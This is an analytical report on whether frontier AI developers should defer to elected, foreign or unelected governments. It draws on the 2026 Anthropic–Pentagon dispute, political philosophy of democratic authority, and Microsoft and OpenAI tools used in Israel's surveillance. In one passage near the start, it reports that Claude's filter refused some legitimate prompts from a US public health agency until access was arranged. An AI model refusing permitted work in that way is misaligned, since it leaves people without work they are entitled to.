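# Selling frontier AI to foreign and non-democratic governments: how far deference to elected governments extends

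## Background: governments as customers for frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies build these models, the leading ones mostly in the United States, and they sell to governments, businesses and individuals. A government customer may be a ministry, an army, an intelligence service or a state-controlled company. US defence and intelligence agencies, for example, have used Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, since 2024.

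Unlike other customers, governments make laws, command armed forces and, where they hold elections, answer to voters. Some people conclude that a developer should defer to an elected government when the two disagree about how that government uses AI. This argument became public in February 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Whether it also applies to elected foreign governments, or to unelected ones, is a separate question. The answer depends partly on what a developer can still see and stop after it sells a model.

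### Four ways to deliver a model

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights and sell remote access, so customers use the model over a network while the weights stay on machines that someone else runs. Governments also pay for help with fitting AI into their systems. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) covered this work and was worth up to $200 million over two years. Records that The Intercept sued to obtain point to similarly close ties between the military and OpenAI, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

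The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed public account of what a developer can see. On the public service, which is open to businesses and private users, Anthropic's safeguards detect activity it considers harmful as it happens and sometimes block it. Government agencies using this service are treated like any other customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using commercial Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model for its work. Nobody at the agency appears to have suspected malice, but the company's filter had limited what the agency could ask for a time.

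A cloud provider or software contractor often stands between the developer and the government agency. This intermediary runs the machines, accepts the developer's terms and passes access on to the agency. Its arrangement with the developer determines what the developer sees, and it is best placed to cut off a particular user because it runs the machines. The developer can end its supply contract, but other customers may depend on the same contract. The products differ too. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Department of War runs frontier models both on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, with different suppliers and security levels for each. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves), and that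 twenty minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

A developer can see very little of how its model is used on a classified network. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role there ended when it handed over the model. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. A monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The developer can still influence the model's character before delivery, because the refusals the model learned in training are part of the weights it delivers. It also has a say over the next version, because Claude cannot be updated like ordinary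 software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before it goes into use.

The last channel is a copy on the government's own machines. A government can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and nobody outside will know what it does with the model or be able to switch it off. It can also retrain the copy to remove the developer's refusals. Chinese companies have led in this kind of release. Duffy wrote in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, soon after the February quarrel, that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for over 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Sovereign deployments, versions set up for one state and often on its territory, can fall anywhere in this range of channels, depending on who runs the machines and who holds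 the weights.

### Use restrictions

A use restriction is a term in a developer's policy or contract that forbids certain uses of its model. The developer can police the restriction on its public service, but on a classified network it is what the California court called "a purely contractual limit", and the developer depends on the customer to comply.

Duffy points out how little backs such a promise. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department in late February 2026 and announced three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. It also negotiated structural safeguards, which Duffy grants are "not insignificant". But OpenAI said that if the government broke the terms, it could terminate the contract. Duffy objects that Anthropic had assumed it was equally free to leave, and the government punished it. A developer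 also has to learn of a breach before it can terminate the contract, and if it cannot see prompts, it will usually learn from a contractor, a journalist or the customer itself.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the military. By January 2026 the policy for the department's platforms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The two remaining prohibitions were on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop. The department had operated under these limits for some time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting.

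In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Anthropic on 24 February and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military procurement, or the government might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

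Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, gave the written justification afterwards in a four-page memorandum. He feared that Anthropic might disable or alter the model in the middle of an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders, in a December meeting, had expected the department to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, that operation was the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Before the designation, Amodei had assured the department that the company had no objection to that use.

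Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had acted under two laws. On 27 August 2026 the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which refers to an "adversary" who might "sabotage" a system. On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a broader 2018 law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026, quoting the opinion). The majority read that law to cover any person who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive.

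The two courts largely agree about the technology. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door and no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department cannot keep using models that remain "trapped in amber". A developer that cannot control a deployed model may therefore still have considerable influence over its successor, which matters to a military that must keep up with the frontier. Judge Henderson, in dissent, thought that the word "manipulate" required deception, and that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. Her reading seems to fit Anthropic's conduct better, since the company had stated both limits openly in its contracts.

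Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running summary of the litigation. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

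The other companies have already replaced Anthropic as suppliers at the Pentagon. Michael told Vincent in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report, said the department had stopped using Claude by early October. Later that month Michael said that a return was not up for discussion (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026). The break did not extend to the whole government. Anthropic gave several agencies access to Mythos, a newer model, in the spring, and in August the California court noted that the government was still discussing joint work on the model.

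### The deference claim

Deferring to a government means letting its judgement replace or outrank one's own on the same question. In its simplest form, the deference claim is that a developer should defer to an elected government about how that government uses AI, because officials answer to voters and companies do not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said "we are not elected". Hegseth made the same point, writing that the President and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

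Authority, the standing to create a duty to obey, is stronger than deference. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was a claim to authority, since using the Act would have left Anthropic no choice about supplying the model. Many who side with the department ask for less. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Thayer (2026) criticised the California decision but accepted that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". Thayer objected to a vendor of critical software selling to the military while reserving control over lawful uses.

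Anthropic accepted part of the claim. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and told Michael that the two limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and where they fail. That reply is strong on autonomous weapons, because the issue there was whether Claude is reliable enough, and a developer has evidence on reliability that a general lacks. The reply is weaker on surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but its main complaint was that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen what AI makes possible. Whether a law is adequate is a political question, and the point about elections is strongest on such questions.

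Deferring to an elected government still requires deciding which part of it to defer to. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) agreed with the Pentagon that it should keep ultimate authority over lawful use, but argued that legislators should openly debate the limits on military AI and set them in statute, rather than leave them to a deal between a cabinet secretary and a chief executive. On this view, a company that defers to Hegseth is deferring only to the executive branch, before Congress has legislated on the question.

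### What the dispute left open

This dispute was between a company and its home government, so no one had to say what a developer owes to a foreign government. Hegseth appealed to the American people, and Castro looked to Congress for a remedy. Anthropic's surveillance limit protected Americans, and the same policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence.

It is unclear which country's voters the deference claim refers to. A foreign elected government answers to its own voters, who are not the developer's fellow citizens, and its use of AI may affect people in a third country. The stated reason for deferring does not apply at all to a non-democratic state, meaning one whose rulers cannot be removed through free and fair elections. The meaning of "all lawful purposes" also varies by buyer. In the United States, the phrase refers to law that courts can enforce against the government, as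 the California court did. Where rulers write the law and control the judges, the phrase may exclude very little. Whether a developer still has any reason to defer in these cases depends on why elections should matter to it, and philosophers give more than one reason.

Export control laws also limit a developer's choice of foreign customers. They require government permission before certain goods, software or knowledge reach foreign places or people.

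## Why an elected government might deserve deference, and which governments the reasons cover

People who say that an AI company should give way to an elected government may mean that the company has a duty to obey the government, a reason to defer to it, or a duty to supply it. Each of these claims needs its own argument.

An example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a developer forbids customers to use its model for bulk analysis of residents' communications, which means sorting the messages of everyone who lives in a country rather than those of named suspects. Three governments ask the developer to lift the ban: its home government in Washington, an elected foreign government, and an unelected one. Each cites a terrorist threat and correctly points out that its own law permits the practice.

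### Obeying, deferring and supplying

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008), a philosophical defence of democracy, defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. It defines legitimacy as whether a state is morally permitted to issue and enforce its commands. If a tax demand creates no moral duty to pay, the state lacks authority on that matter. If it would be wrong to jail someone for not paying, a state that does so acts illegitimately.

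Governments exercise authority by issuing commands, and an offer to buy is not a command. When the US government asks the developer to change its terms, the developer has nothing yet to obey, however much authority the government has. Congress could pass a law compelling the company to supply the model, and the company would then have to consider whether the government's authority extends that far. An elected foreign government can issue commands too, but mainly to people and companies within its jurisdiction, and a developer can usually comply with its laws by not operating there.

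Deference is about whose judgement should count. The developer might conclude that a government is better placed to decide whether bulk analysis is justified, and could still decline to take part. Similarly, a surgeon may accept that a patient has the last word on whether to have cosmetic surgery but refuse to perform it.

A duty to supply therefore needs a separate justification, such as a contract in which the developer promised the service or a valid law that compels it. An emergency in which only this model could prevent a great many deaths might also create a duty, but that duty would come from the lives at stake, and it would not matter much who had elected the government that asked.

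Developers rarely refuse outright, which complicates the question. Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon but exclude two uses. A seller who attaches conditions may seem closer to overruling the government than to declining to take part, and much of the 2026 argument was about this difference.

### Whether refusal is undemocratic

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, gave the best-known version of the case that elected leaders alone should set military limits. *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026), an essay for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports and answers it. Luckey asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He argued that even an innocuous term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who is a civilian and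 what counts as targeting. If the vendor sets the term, it gets a say in those decisions, which look like government policy.

The ban on bulk analysis raises the same difficulty. If an intelligence service searches the messages of everyone who passed through one airport last week, someone has to decide whether that is bulk analysis or a targeted search. The developer's lawyers could decide, but voters did not choose them.

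Wiblin replies that Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean two different things. Wiblin agrees that democracy requires the public to choose its leaders and those leaders to make decisions about national security, but he denies that it requires private people to supply their labour and products for any purpose, on terms the government alone sets, under threat of ruin. He associates that power with states like China and North Korea. He also accepts that a government may reasonably prefer a supplier without scruples about how its products are used, and that this might have justified ending Anthropic's contract.

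This reply refutes the claim that the company had a duty to supply, but it is a weaker answer to Luckey's worry about vendors interpreting their own terms during a contract. The facts of the dispute partly support that worry. Anthropic could not enforce its terms on classified systems, but the department said it expected real-time calls about exceptions, which are close to what Luckey feared. A buyer can guard against this by insisting on precise terms or by going elsewhere.

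Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits, because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans preferred, by nearly two to one, that AI companies be able to limit how the military uses their products. The poll counts against the charge that Anthropic was thwarting the public. It supports little beyond that, because voters elect officials partly so that policy does not follow each poll, and few people who defend the company today would want it to drop its limits if next year's poll went the other way.

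*Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) presents a less heroic picture of the company. Sanders and Schneier hold that both sides were free to walk away, and that only the government's threats were out of place. The Pentagon "buys products that kill people all the time", so they think it can reasonably demand AI that meets its needs. They consider Anthropic's stance mostly posturing, with real value as branding. The company had already signed a partnership with the surveillance firm Palantir in 2024. They conclude that the public should trust neither party and should press for new law on what the military may do with AI and how far the government may coerce its suppliers.

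That remedy resembles Castro's call for Congress to set the limits, and it seems right for a dispute inside a working democracy. Americans can ask their legislature to prohibit bulk analysis, and citizens of the elected foreign state can ask theirs, but residents of the unelected state have no legislature that must listen to them. The developer therefore needs to know which of its reasons for deferring to Washington depend on institutions like an elected legislature.

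### Six reasons and three governments

Six reasons for deference recur in the philosophical literature and in the 2026 debate. They do not cover the same governments.

| Reason for deference | Home government (US) | Elected foreign government | Unelected government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens authorised it | Yes, within limits | In part | No |
| Voters can remove it | Yes, for uses that voters know about | Yes, for harm to its own voters | No |
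| Courts and legislatures check it | As far as the checks work | As far as the checks work | Seldom |
| It knows things the company does not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company belongs to its political community | Yes | Slightly, through local offices | No, unless the developer is based there |
| Private firms should not hold such power | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reason for deference that applies equally to every government cannot explain why elections matter. Anyone who relies on such a reason must either accept that it also favours granting an unelected government's request or add a reason that distinguishes elected governments.

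### Authorisation by citizens

The simplest argument for deference is that citizens consented to their government, so its decisions carry their approval. Estlund points out that most people never consented to the government that rules them. He proposes "normative consent" instead, under which refusing to consent to an authority does not count if the refusal would be wrong. It is far from obvious that citizens have a duty to consent, and even less obvious that a company in California would do wrong by declining to place itself under a government on another continent.

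Thomas Christiano bases authority on equality, an approach he set out in *The authority of democracy* (2004), later developed in a book, and summarised in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011). People who share a society disagree about what justice requires, and each has an interest in having their judgement respected. They can still visibly treat one another as equals if they settle their common affairs by a process in which each has an equal say. Christiano calls this public equality. A member who ignores the outcome puts their own judgement above everyone else's.

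This argument gives the US government a real claim to the developer's deference. The developer's American executives had the same vote as anyone else, and if Congress had openly debated bulk analysis and approved it, they would need more than their own disagreement to justify refusing. The claim is weaker if a cabinet secretary relies on a statute that predates the technology, because citizens have not had an equal say on the question, even through their representatives.

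Christiano also holds that democracy loses its authority when an assembly knowingly passes legislation that violates the core of democratic or liberal rights. He lists privacy among the liberal rights, with freedom of conscience, association and expression. A law that lets the state sort every resident's messages comes close to violating that core, and may well violate it. Bulk analysis is therefore one of the worst cases in which to invoke democratic authority, even for the home government.

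The political theorist Corey Brettschneider thinks Christiano makes this limit too strong. In Brettschneider's view, a democratic decision always has some weight, and a violation of rights has to outweigh it. Christiano replies with the case of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. The harm is small compared with the will of a whole legislature, yet the decision seems to deserve no respect at all. If Brettschneider is right, the developer must give some weight even to a bad surveillance law, whereas if Christiano is right, the law has no weight if it violates core rights clearly enough.

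Voters' authorisation of their government gives a foreign developer only a partial reason to defer to it. Christiano says that outsiders have duties to respect a democracy's decisions, because these reflect the interests of its members, which matter as much as the outsiders' own. But respecting a decision usually means not obstructing it. A developer would plainly fail in this duty by sabotaging a foreign parliament's surveillance programme, though declining to sell the software leaves the parliament free to buy from someone else or build its own.

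This argument does not support deferring to an unelected government. Its residents may approve of it, but it has not given them an equal say, and an outside company has no reliable way to find out whether they approve.

### Removal by voters

Elections might matter because of what they lead governments to do. Estlund argues that if fairness were the whole point of democracy, a country could choose between candidates by tossing a coin. A coin toss treats everyone equally, since nobody can influence the result, and it costs much less than an election. Since nobody would accept it, he concludes that people value democracy partly because they expect voters' views to be better than chance. His theory, epistemic proceduralism, requires that the procedure tend to produce good decisions and that its justification be acceptable to all reasonable points of view.

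Some evidence links elections to good treatment. Christiano cites statistical studies, one covering 1976 to 1996, which find that robust democracies with high participation and real competition protect basic rights significantly better than authoritarian states do, and better than weaker democracies do. The difference between robust and weak democracies matters for foreign sales because a developer that asks only whether a government won an election will treat them alike. Sanders and Schneier similarly object that Dario Amodei's hope of arming the democracies against the autocracies assumes that "nominal democracies" share a commitment to public wellbeing and democratic control.

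Unlike membership, the possibility of removal is also a reason to defer to elected foreign governments. A government that fears losing the next election has a motive to treat its voters decently, whether or not the developer's staff are among them. As far as that government's own citizens are concerned, the developer can give this reason roughly the same weight as it would at home.

Surveillance weakens the reason in both countries, however. Voters cannot punish a use they never hear about, and intelligence services do not disclose what they do with residents' messages. A government that reads its opponents' messages can also make itself harder to remove. The reason is also weaker for what Christiano calls persistent minorities, groups that are always or almost always outvoted. He regards their situation as a violation of public equality in itself. If the model mostly flags members of such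 a group, the majority is unlikely to object on their behalf.

Unelected rulers sometimes fall to revolts, and fear of this can restrain them too. But a tool that sorts everyone's messages would help a ruler discover a revolt early, so supplying it would remove some of the restraint that a developer might have been counting on.

### Courts and legislatures

A company may also defer because someone else checks the government. Christiano judges judicial review by its results, asking whether a given system reliably strikes down laws that violate public equality and reliably lets other laws pass. He was not sure that the American system did. The developer needs to ask much the same question about each of the three governments.

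In the United States, at least, the checks have some force, as Anthropic's partial success in court showed. They have less force over secret programmes, because residents cannot sue if they do not know that a model has flagged their messages.

The strength of the checks on an elected foreign government varies by country, and by subject within a country. A state's courts may be strict about police searches but very lenient about intelligence work. A foreign government's checks may also be stronger than the American ones, and where they are, this reason for deference favours that government over the developer's own.

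This reason could in principle favour an unelected government too. A state without elections but with independent judges and strong privacy law would do better on this count than an elected government that had packed its courts. Christiano doubts that this matters much in practice. He describes liberal authoritarian states as anomalies and thinks authoritarian states cannot be relied on to protect basic rights. A developer should also check which cases the courts can hear. A foreign supplier sees judges enforce commercial contracts fairly, but those judges may never get to hear a resident's complaint against the security service.

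Where this reason applies, it supports deference to the results of the checking, such as a statute or a court judgment. If no court or legislature has examined a practice, it gives little support for deferring to a ministry's opinion that the practice is lawful.

### Knowledge

The most influential account of authority in terms of better judgement is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", which he revisited in a 2006 article, *The Problem of Authority*. Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. Roughly, he argues that one party has authority over another when the second would act better on the reasons it already has by following the first's directives than by relying on its own judgement. Getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding for oneself.

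Governments often seem to meet this test on security. The intelligence service knows which plots it has uncovered and what other methods it has tried, and the developer does not. But the developer knows more about how often its model misreads sarcasm or a minority language. Neither has special expertise on the question that most needs an answer, which is whether people should have to live under this kind of surveillance.

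Estlund would object to inferring authority directly from knowledge, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy." Even if a person knows what ought to be done, who should be in charge remains an open question. Patients defer to doctors because doctors know more, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund's objection applies to authority and largely doesn't affect deference, since a developer can treat an intelligence service as well informed without treating it as a boss.

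The larger difficulty is that a government needn't be elected to have relevant knowledge. Officials in an unelected government also know things about local threats that nobody in California knows. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot explain why democratic decisions should be sounder than others, and so cannot account for specifically democratic authority. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, argues that many kinds of state may have some authority, for example because they coordinate people or possess expertise, but that every state also has "authority gaps", laws that do not bind the people they address. The question is whether democracies have fewer of these gaps.

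Raz's own test helps here because it requires a directive to serve reasons that the follower already has. A service may be very good at finding peaceful dissidents, but the developer has no reason to want them found, so deferring to that expertise would not help it act on its own reasons. The developer therefore has to trust a government's aims before it can make use of the government's knowledge. That trust will usually depend on whether voters can remove the government and whether courts can check it. Knowledge strengthens the case for deferring to a government that is accountable in these ways, but on its own it is a weak reason to defer.

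### Membership

If the home government has a special claim, it is because the developer belongs to the society it governs. Raz discusses the idea that identifying with a political community, or belonging to it, may bear on authority. Christiano has a more exact notion, the "common world", in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with nearly all of everyone else's. He thinks modern states come close to this because their people share a single system of law, education and public services, and he guesses that in many states the description fits 80 to 90 percent of the population. People in a common world have roughly equal stakes in how it develops, so they have a fair claim to an equal say.

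A company's owners and most of its staff may well live in that common world, even though the company itself is not a person and does not vote. The company also relies on the same courts, power grid and national defence as its neighbours. When the US government asks for help against a threat to the people it governs, some of those people are the company's own employees. This seems a good reason to give its requests more weight than those of other governments. The company need not stay silent when it disagrees, since members of a democracy have every right to criticise its policies and try to change them.

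Very little of this applies to an elected foreign government. A developer with a data centre and two hundred employees in a foreign country shares some interests with that country and has a duty to follow local law in running the office. Christiano says people in different states usually have some interdependence of interests, "just not enough for a common world".

Membership is not enough on its own to justify deference either. Suppose the developer were based in the unelected state. It would depend on that state's roads and courts just as an American company depends on American ones. If dependence were enough, the developer would owe the state's rulers help in reading everyone's messages. Most people who appeal to membership would reject this. They seem to mean membership on equal terms, which brings back the equal say that Christiano's argument started from. Membership explains why one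 elected government has a greater claim to deference than another, but not why elected governments have a claim at all.

### The power of private firms

The last reason is that the company lacks standing. Nobody elected its executives, they answer to shareholders, and they should not be deciding what a country's security services may do. Christiano argues that if a majority might violate a minority's rights, it is hard to see how handing power to an even smaller minority would reliably help. He did not make this argument about companies, but it strengthens the point because an AI company's board is a very small minority.

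How much power a developer exercises by refusing a government depends on the government's alternatives. In March 2026, Sanders and Schneier described the leading models as close to interchangeable. Users preferred the best model over the second or even the tenth only about six times in ten, and the Pentagon already had dozens of open-weight models that no vendor could withdraw. The department later succeeded in moving its classified work to other suppliers, which supports their view. A refusal only inconveniences a buyer that can replace the supplier in a few months. If one developer were far ahead of the rest, or all the leading developers adopted the same ban, a few executives would hold something close to a veto, and the objection would be much stronger.

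Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, took the worry about private power furthest. As Wiblin reports it, Thompson argued that AI as powerful as Amodei says would give its makers a power base to rival the US military, which no government would tolerate. He concluded that Anthropic had to accept a subservient position or expect the government to try to destroy it. Wiblin objects that Thompson moves from predicting what powerful states will do to telling people what they ought to accept. Thompson's reasoning also doesn't depend on the government being elected. An unelected government would be at least as unwilling to tolerate a rival, and might have fewer scruples about how it responded.

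If the reason for deferring to a government is that a private firm shouldn't hold the power to decide, it supports deferring to any state, including an unelected one. Supporters could answer that they object to unaccountable power, of which private power is one example. That is a better principle, but it also counts against unelected governments, and it then adds little to the reasons about voters and courts.

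Supplying every government does not keep a private firm out of politics either. A developer that lifts its ban for all three governments gives a tool for reading everyone's messages to rulers who previously lacked it, and this may affect who holds power in the state with the unelected government more than any refusal would. The firm makes a consequential choice either way, and it needs a reason for that choice besides its own lack of a mandate.

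### People without a vote

So far the example has concerned a government and its own voters. But some of the residents whose messages the model sorts are foreigners who cannot vote, and many of the messages come from people abroad. The decision affects both groups, though they have no part in making it.

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that the usual justification for giving a say to people who share a territory or a history is that their interests are interlinked. If that is the reason, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, including people the law does not bind. For example, a national fishing quota affects foreign fishermen even though it binds only domestic ones.

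Goodin then argues that the people affected by a decision must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. An electorate has to exist before it can decide anything, and until it decides, nobody knows whom the decision will actually affect. Since almost anything might appear on the agenda, the principle means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Goodin accepts that this is impossible and suggests instead that international law should make states compensate the outsiders they affect.

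A narrower principle supports a similar conclusion. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, starts from personal autonomy, which requires, among other things, that a person not be subjected to another's will through coercion. Coercion always invades this independence, even when it leaves the person with plenty of good options. A democratic state therefore owes a justification to everyone it coerces, through a process in which they can take part. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, with police dogs, detention and deportation. So a state that decides alone who may enter exercises power over people it has excluded from the decision. Abizadeh concludes that the demos, the people entitled to rule, is "in principle unbounded".

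In the surveillance example, the two principles cover different people. A foreign student living in the country is subject to its police and courts, so she has a claim under both. Her mother, who writes to her from abroad, is affected as soon as a model sorts her letters, but it is less clear that anyone has coerced her. If the border police later turn her away because of something she wrote, she is in the position Abizadeh describes. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest that being subject to the law is best understood as one way of being affected by it, which would give the mother a claim from the time the model sorts her letters.

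Several philosophers deny that outsiders have a claim to take part in a state's democratic decisions. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a 2021 reply to Abizadeh, argues that a state owes democratic justification only to people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. Rodin (2025) holds in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?* that legitimacy is a matter between a state and its own citizens, and that Abizadeh's view would make it a question that could never be settled.

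The best reply is in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song 2012), because it is based on what democracy needs in order to work. Political equality requires secure rights and a real opportunity to influence decisions, as well as a vote, and states provide these. Citizens also have to trust one another enough to listen and compromise, and they need representatives who know whom they represent. An electorate that changed with every decision, or included the whole world, would have none of this. Song concludes that a state's territory should mark the limits of the demos. This rule seems to support the student's claim to a vote, but it excludes her mother.

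Song seems right that an elected foreign government need not give everyone in the world a vote. But the argument does not establish all that a defender of deference needs, because Song distinguishes political equality among the members of a state from the moral equality of all human beings, and the mother keeps her moral equality even without a vote. Voters' power to remove a government gave the developer a reason to expect that it would treat them decently, but gives no such assurance about how it would treat her. The developer therefore has less reason to defer when a use affects people outside the electorate, and this applies equally to the US government and foreign ones.

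Christiano offers a partial remedy. He thinks that, for now, Europeans have their say in what happens in the United States through negotiation between governments, provided the governments are representative and neither takes unfair advantage of the other. The mother has therefore been represented if she lives in a democracy that has negotiated a surveillance agreement with her daughter's new country, but probably not if her government is unelected.

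The developer cannot claim to speak for her either, since she did not elect it and it may know nothing about her country. But it doesn't need a mandate from her to decline to read her letters, though it would need one to impose a surveillance policy in her name.

Anthropic's surveillance limit looks odd in this light, since it covered Americans but not people abroad, who cannot vote against the government that would be watching them. One defence is that surveillance at home threatens elections, and with them most of the reasons for deferring to the US government. That is a good argument for protecting Americans, but it does not explain why the company should give less protection to people abroad, who may also use its models.

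## Foreign elected governments as military and intelligence customers

Israel is the best publicly documented case of American technology companies supplying a foreign elected government. Israeli voters can remove their government, but Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank have no vote in Israeli elections, even though the Israeli army monitors their calls, arrests them and, in wartime, selects targets among them. A supplier that defers to Israel's government because it answers to voters is therefore often deferring to it on the treatment of people who have no say in electing it.

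### Commercial AI in the Gaza war

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press article based on internal company data and interviews, reports that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI models at nearly 200 times the pre-attack level. The data it kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) by July 2024, and its use of Microsoft's computing power rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. The storage and computing figures are a better guide to scale, because a 200-fold rise can start from a very small base.

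An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate calls, texts and voice messages gathered through mass surveillance. The officer said analysts searched the results and cross-checked them against Israel's own targeting systems. On this account, the commercial models were used a step or two before the choice of a target. The investigation did not establish that an OpenAI model selected anyone to be killed.

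Mistakes at the earlier step can still be fatal. One officer had seen targeting errors caused by bad machine translations of Arabic into Hebrew, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model Whisper sometimes invents text. The Israeli military replied that analysts and senior officers examine each target independently, and that the tools had many times helped it reduce civilian casualties.

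OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, which was consistent with the findings because the military bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. About a year earlier, OpenAI had replaced a ban on military use with permission for national security uses "that align with our mission". A developer that sells through a cloud company can supply a foreign military without deciding to, and in this case Microsoft made the decisions about Israel.

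### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft apparently first acknowledged its part in the war in May 2025, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what Israel's government did on other companies' clouds. The finding therefore covered only the military work that Microsoft could observe.

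On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published an investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's report, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and eleven sources in the company and Israeli intelligence. The unit's commander had met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in late 2021 and won support for a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud platform. Until then the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. With Azure it began storing the calls of millions, and its staff described the aim as "a million calls an hour".

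The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. They did not show how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. A later Guardian report, excerpted in Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military*, put the intercepted calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, which would be about 140 million hours at the same ratio.

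Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it would "find the excuse" in the archive. Other sources said that the system had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. These accounts can all be true, because a store of nearly everyone's calls will contain both real plots and material for a pretext.

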